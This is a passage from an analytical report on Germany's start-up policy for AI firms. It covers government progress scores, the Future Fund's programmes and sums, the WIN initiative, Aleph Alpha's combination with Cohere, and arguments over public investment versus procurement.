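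The AI measures did worse than the strategy as a whole. Six of the measures described above concern AI directly or health data for algorithms: the vouchers, the events for AI start-ups and smaller firms, health data, joint testing, AI sandboxes and the AI centre. Only joint testing and the AI centre were green in 2023, and neither was a priority. Under the government's own formula, the six measures score two of nine points, or 22 percent, about half the overall score.

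The first report is also inconsistent about what had not started. Its chart for the data field shows 13 percent in red, but its table marks none of the nine data measures red. The difference is two of 15 points, the weight of one priority measure, so officials may have upgraded a measure in the table and forgotten to update the chart. The only red measure in the whole table is a planned innovation lab for testing start-ups' digital products in health care.

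By September 2024 the overall score had risen to 81 percent, but two fields that were very important for AI were well behind, with data at 60 percent and sandboxes at 40 percent.

The more serious weakness is that "green" was defined too loosely. It included measures that were still running, which makes sense for a permanent advice service but sets no point at which a measure counts as finished. Some measures only promised to examine a question, so the government could claim success by examining it. The one green sandbox measure in 2023 was a promise to encourage states and municipalities to run sandboxes. The government had supplied a handbook and set up a working group with the states, and the rating did not depend on whether any new sandboxes resulted.

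The score therefore measures what officials did and is weak evidence of whether start-ups were better off. To find that out, the government would have had to repeat the question behind the 38 percent figure or count the smaller firms that bought AI from a start-up for the first time. The two reports' overviews of start-up statistics include neither number.

The government acknowledged part of the problem in both reports, cautioning that the measures differ greatly in importance and effort and that readers should take the percentages together with the descriptions. In his foreword to the second report, Habeck argued that the work was already producing results, citing a 15 percent rise in new start-ups in the first half of 2024 over the previous half-year. BMWK also reported that the number of new AI start-ups had risen by 67 percent in 2023. But that was the first full year after the release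 of ChatGPT, when founders in many countries were turning to AI. The strategy's main AI measures were still in preparation, so most of the rise would probably have happened without it.

### What the 2026 strategy kept

The next government presented its own Startup and Scaleup Strategy in July 2026, with 152 measures in eight fields. It put its main emphasis on scaleups, which are start-ups that have found their market and are growing fast, and, for the first time, on companies in security and defence. The consultation was larger than in 2022, with about 300 submissions and ten workshops.

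Data and sandboxes no longer have their own fields. Data access now falls under public contracts and competition, and sandboxes fall under education, spin-offs and the transfer of research into products. The government still names both among its "top measures", the nearest equivalent to the priorities of 2022. These now include AI sandboxes, which were not a priority before. The new list places them in health care, where developers face medical-device law as well as the AI Act. This is close to the idea behind the innovation lab that was marked red in 2023.

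The list also includes the Data Act, which has gone from a proposal under negotiation to a law in force. A new item is an "Agentic AI Hub", for AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Its place in the field on public contracts suggests that the government again sees public offices as early users of AI from start-ups. The same field includes a proposal for a special threshold below which authorities could award contracts directly to start-ups, without a full tender. This proposal is more closely related to Bitkom's figure.

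The top measures include neither the AI vouchers, a priority in 2022, nor the German Accelerator's AI centre. They do include cooperation between start-ups and established companies, which the vouchers were meant to promote.

The new government has again promised yearly progress reports. It has attached more explicit conditions than its predecessor, making every measure depend on available money and staff and on EU state aid rules. It also plans an "efficiency check" of the federal programmes that support and finance start-ups. The 2022 strategy had already promised a comprehensive evaluation of all such programmes.

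## Public capital and the growth of German AI start-ups

The government's case for investing public money in start-ups began with how much of the funding for successful European firms came from US investors. They had supplied 63 percent of the funding of Europe's 20 largest growth firms, according to a study by Reiner Braun and colleagues that BMWK cited in the Start-up Strategy. The government called this worrying for technological sovereignty, innovation and jobs. It wanted German and European investors to offer larger sums so that growing firms would not have to leave for lack of money.

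The 63 percent figure covers large European firms in general, so it is weak evidence about German AI firms. Foreign funding also does not mean that a company has left Germany, since one with American shareholders can keep its staff and research there. The risk comes later, if the owners move the headquarters closer to their money or sell to a foreign buyer.

Christmann's known statements address the subject only in general terms. On the European Patent Office's page *Anna Christmann*, she called digital innovation "imperative for Europe to maintain global competitiveness" and achieve its climate goals. Her known statements do not discuss how to finance AI firms or single out any company for support, so the detailed case for public capital comes from the government.

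### How the Future Fund invests

The Future Fund is a group of programmes that KfW, the state-owned development bank, coordinates. The government provided 10 billion euros for investment by the end of 2030 and wanted private investors to bring the total to 30 billion.

Up to 8.5 billion of the 10 billion is a guarantee to KfW rather than cash from the federal budget, and the other 1.5 billion is permission to commit budget money for later years, according to the Greens' questions in the Bundesregierung's *Start-up- und Skalierungsfinanzierung* (2026). Taxpayers thus carry much of the risk. In return, profits from the fund's investments go to the federal budget.

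AI came first in the strategy's list of preferred fields, ahead of quantum technology, hydrogen, medicine and several others. The government did not reserve a share of the money for any of them.

The programmes differ mainly in who picks the companies. The DeepTech & Climate Fund buys stakes in start-ups directly, alongside private investors, and can hold them for a long time. The Growth Fund (Wachstumsfonds Deutschland) and the European Tech Champions Initiative put money into private venture capital funds, whose managers choose the start-ups.

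| Programme | How it invests | Total size in March 2026, up to |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTech & Climate Fund | Direct stakes in high-tech firms | 1.0 billion euros |
| Scale-up Direct | Direct stakes alongside private funds | 1.0 billion euros |
| HTGF Opportunity | Later rounds of firms that a state-backed fund financed early | 0.7 billion euros |
| Growth Fund | Stakes in venture capital funds | 1.0 billion euros |
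| European Tech Champions Initiative | Stakes in large European growth funds | 3.6 billion euros |
| Venture Tech Growth Financing | Loans to growing technology firms | 1.2 billion euros |

These totals include other investors' money. About two thirds of the Growth Fund came from private institutions such as pension funds and insurers. According to the German government, Germany supplied one billion of the 3.75 billion euros that governments and other backers had pledged to the European initiative by September 2023.

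Investing through other funds spreads the risk and brings in managers who know the market, but it makes the public money hard to trace. If the Growth Fund puts 20 million euros into a 200-million-euro venture capital fund, and that fund invests 10 million in an AI company, the Growth Fund's share of the investment is one million. Since only a third of the Growth Fund is public money, the state has put about 330,000 euros into the company, and it did not choose the company itself.

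### How much reached AI firms

By the end of 2023 the Future Fund had committed 1.9 billion euros and paid out 475 million, according to BMWK. The gap is normal because venture capital funds call in their investors' money over several years, as they find companies to invest in. The ministry said both figures were in line with its plans.

No separate total for AI firms has been established. BMWK's 2024 chapter on finance and the government's March 2026 answer list the money by programme, not by technology. The Future Fund had paid out 475 million euros across all fields by the end of 2023, so AI firms cannot have received more than that from it by then, and they probably received far less.

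The DeepTech & Climate Fund's direct stakes are easier to trace. The first two were in a start-up with a new 3D-printing process and a supplier of control software for heavy machinery. Either firm may use AI, but neither is an AI developer in the way Aleph Alpha was. By September 2024, some 19 months after it started, the fund held ten stakes worth about 43 million euros, only about 4 percent of its one billion euros. The average stake of 4.3 million euros can fund a young company's early growth round but is far too little to train a large model.

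In February 2024 the government released another 1.75 billion euros for young technology firms, most of it from the Future Fund's reserve. Up to 850 million euros of this was for direct stakes in start-ups in fields such as AI. The government wanted KfW Capital, the bank's venture capital arm, to start investing this money by the end of 2024. The programme became Scale-up Direct, which had only recently started as of March 2026, too late for German AI firms seeking large funding rounds during Christmann's term. It had grown to as much as one billion euros, for an expected 30 to 50 stakes, but was open to all industries.

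### The WIN initiative

Public money alone could not close the gap, so the government also tried to attract more investment from insurers, pension funds and other large investors. In early 2024 it launched the WIN initiative (growth and innovation capital for Germany) with the finance industry and business associations. The participants set out their investment plans and ten measures in a declaration of intent that September.

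A January 2025 regulation let insurers and pension funds put more money into riskier investments such as venture capital. A bill that would change the tax on reinvested profits and allow share prospectuses entirely in English was still pending that September, according to the Bundesregierung's *Rückenwind für die Finanzierung von Startups und Scaleups* (2025).

By then, the CDU, CSU and SPD had agreed to double WIN's volume to more than 25 billion euros, which implies private pledges of roughly half that sum under Scholz. Investors can put money they pledged under WIN into Future Fund programmes, so the pledges cannot simply be added to the Future Fund's 30 billion euros. WIN was not limited to AI firms or even to start-ups, and the government welcomed benefits for other companies.

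The Greens also asked why the new government had not continued Christmann's unpaid start-up post. The government cited the agreed cut in the number of commissioners and said the ministry remained the contact for start-ups.

The German government's plans for a second Future Fund were still vague in March 2026. The budget allowed commitments of 249 million euros for it, of which one million was due that year and 235 million from 2030 onwards. The fund's real size would depend on a further federal guarantee, but the government had not agreed on the amount.

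### Aleph Alpha's course

Aleph Alpha, the company at the centre of the dispute over foundation models, seemed to show that German investors could finance a rival to OpenAI when it announced a funding round of more than 500 million dollars in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). But *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) puts all the venture capital the company had ever raised at about 126 million dollars. If both figures are right, no more than about a quarter of the 2023 round was venture capital. The rest was presumably in other forms, such as research funding or advance orders.

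It is also unclear how much of the round was public money. BMWK's 2024 chapter on the Future Fund does not mention Aleph Alpha, and the company's best-known backer, the Schwarz Group, is a private retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland. Aleph Alpha is therefore a poor test of whether the Future Fund's investments worked, but a better one of the idea behind the fund, that a German technology company will stay independent if it can raise enough money at home.

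By September 2024 Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to outperform OpenAI and Meta. It still planned to develop large language models, but no longer built its business around them. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," its founder and chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, told Fortune. According to Wikipedia's *Aleph Alpha*, the company lost 18.9 million euros in a year when its revenue was less than one million.

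Aleph Alpha later stopped competing to build large models and parted with Andrulis, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. By 2026 it was developing small language models for companies and public authorities and helping them use the models.

In April 2026 Aleph Alpha and the Canadian AI company Cohere announced that they would combine. The Schwarz Group promised 500 million euros in structured financing (Schwarz Digits, *Sovereign AI for the World*, 2026). The companies signed the agreement in September and expected to complete the deal by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approval. They called it a merger, but *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) cites a person familiar with the deal who said that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha. The combined company will be called Cohere and will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research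 centre in Heidelberg.

Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent, according to a *Handelsblatt* report that Infinity Compliance reproduced. At the reported value of 20 billion dollars, Aleph Alpha's shareholders would hold a stake worth about 2 billion dollars on paper. They may therefore do very well out of a deal that ends the company's independence, so a public fund can earn a good return without keeping a technology company in German hands.

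Aleph Alpha's case only partly fits the government's warning about firms that cannot find money at home. The Schwarz Group had several hundred million euros to invest and chose a larger, Canadian-led company. Aleph Alpha's more immediate problem was that too few customers were paying for its models. More capital would have given it more time, but would not by itself have brought in those customers.

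Canada used public money more forcefully than Germany. According to *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026), the Canadian government agreed in October 2026 to invest up to 1.14 billion dollars in Cohere as part of a round led by the Schwarz Group. That is about as much as the DeepTech & Climate Fund has for all its companies. Cohere made commitments in return. It plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and to invest about 1.2 billion dollars in computing infrastructure there by 2030. This gives Canada more influence over the company than Germany gets from a small stake through a private fund, but it also ties Canadian taxpayers' money to the performance of one firm.

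### Objections to public investment

Officials may follow fashion when they choose which technologies to support. In 2022, the preferred fields included hydrogen and the circular economy, while the plans for the second Future Fund emphasise deep tech, biotechnology, and security and defence. The change partly reflects new needs, but it also follows investors' enthusiasm.

The rules of Scale-up Direct prevent officials from using the programme to back a company that no private investor wants. KfW Capital must keep its stake below 25 percent and invest at the same time and on the same terms as a private fund. Private investors must supply at least half of the round, and at least one must come from outside the funds KfW Capital already works with. The rules do not help if private investors follow the same fashion, because public money then adds to it.

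The sums are also small. Andrulis told the Bundestag in a written statement that many European firms had several orders of magnitude less funding than their competitors, which means at least a hundred times less. Verena Pausder, the head of the start-up association, told Sifted that German start-ups needed more capital or they "won't be large enough to compete". The gap is wide even within Europe. The French AI company Mistral raised three billion euros in September 2026, three times the size of the whole DeepTech & Climate Fund.

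The objection rules out any hope that the Future Fund could finance a German OpenAI, but it matters less for firms that specialise. MyBusinessFuture put the value of the translation company DeepL at 2 billion dollars and that of the defence company Helsing at 12 billion, so German AI firms can become large without competing over general-purpose models. Yet the study *Die nächste Stufe zünden* found that, although Germany had greatly improved its support for deep-tech start-ups in recent years, growing firms often still faced funding gaps.

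The state might do more good as a customer than as an investor. A public contract gives a start-up revenue without taking a share of the company, and gives other buyers a reason to trust the product. *Startups, Investors and Government*, from the digital ministry (BMDS), calls public procurement a powerful way to help start-ups grow. Aleph Alpha had low sales, which a few large public contracts would have addressed more directly than another investor.

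But a start-up has to pay its developers and rent computing power before it has anything to sell, and public buyers are slow. A government that buys a poor product because it is German also leaves its own offices worse off. The industry asked for both investment and public contracts. Bitkom (2025) wanted more money from institutional investors and procurement that suited start-ups, and Bitkom's *Startup- & Scaleup-Strategie* (2025) called for doubling WIN and making the Future Fund permanent. Asking for both makes some sense because investment and contracts help at different stages, but Bitkom represents companies that would benefit from both, so it had little reason to choose between them.

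### The number of AI start-ups in 2025 and 2026

Germany had 935 active AI start-ups in 2025, 36 percent more than a year earlier, according to appliedAI Institute figures cited by MyBusinessFuture. Of these, 124 had raised more than 10 million euros. German AI start-ups raised over two billion dollars in the first half of 2025. There is no firm count for 2026. In June of that year, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) still named funding as one of Europe's main difficulties.

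The growth does not show that German policy worked. The Future Fund mostly finances existing, growing companies, so it can affect the number of new ones only indirectly. Scale-up Direct, its newest programme for direct stakes, came too late to affect a count made in 2025. The boom, like the rise in 2023, also happened outside Germany, and some founders now had good reason to call their product AI when they would once have called it software.

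Total venture capital investment in German start-ups, by contrast, fell from about 15 billion euros in 2021 to 10.7 billion in 2022, and stood at 7.2 billion in 2025. The downturn was worldwide, and rising interest rates explain much of the early fall, so it would be unfair to blame the Future Fund for it. By the same reasoning, the government cannot take credit for the AI boom, which was also worldwide. To measure the effect of its policy, it would have to compare the AI firms that received public capital with similar firms that did not, and check which raised more private money, grew faster and stayed in Germany.
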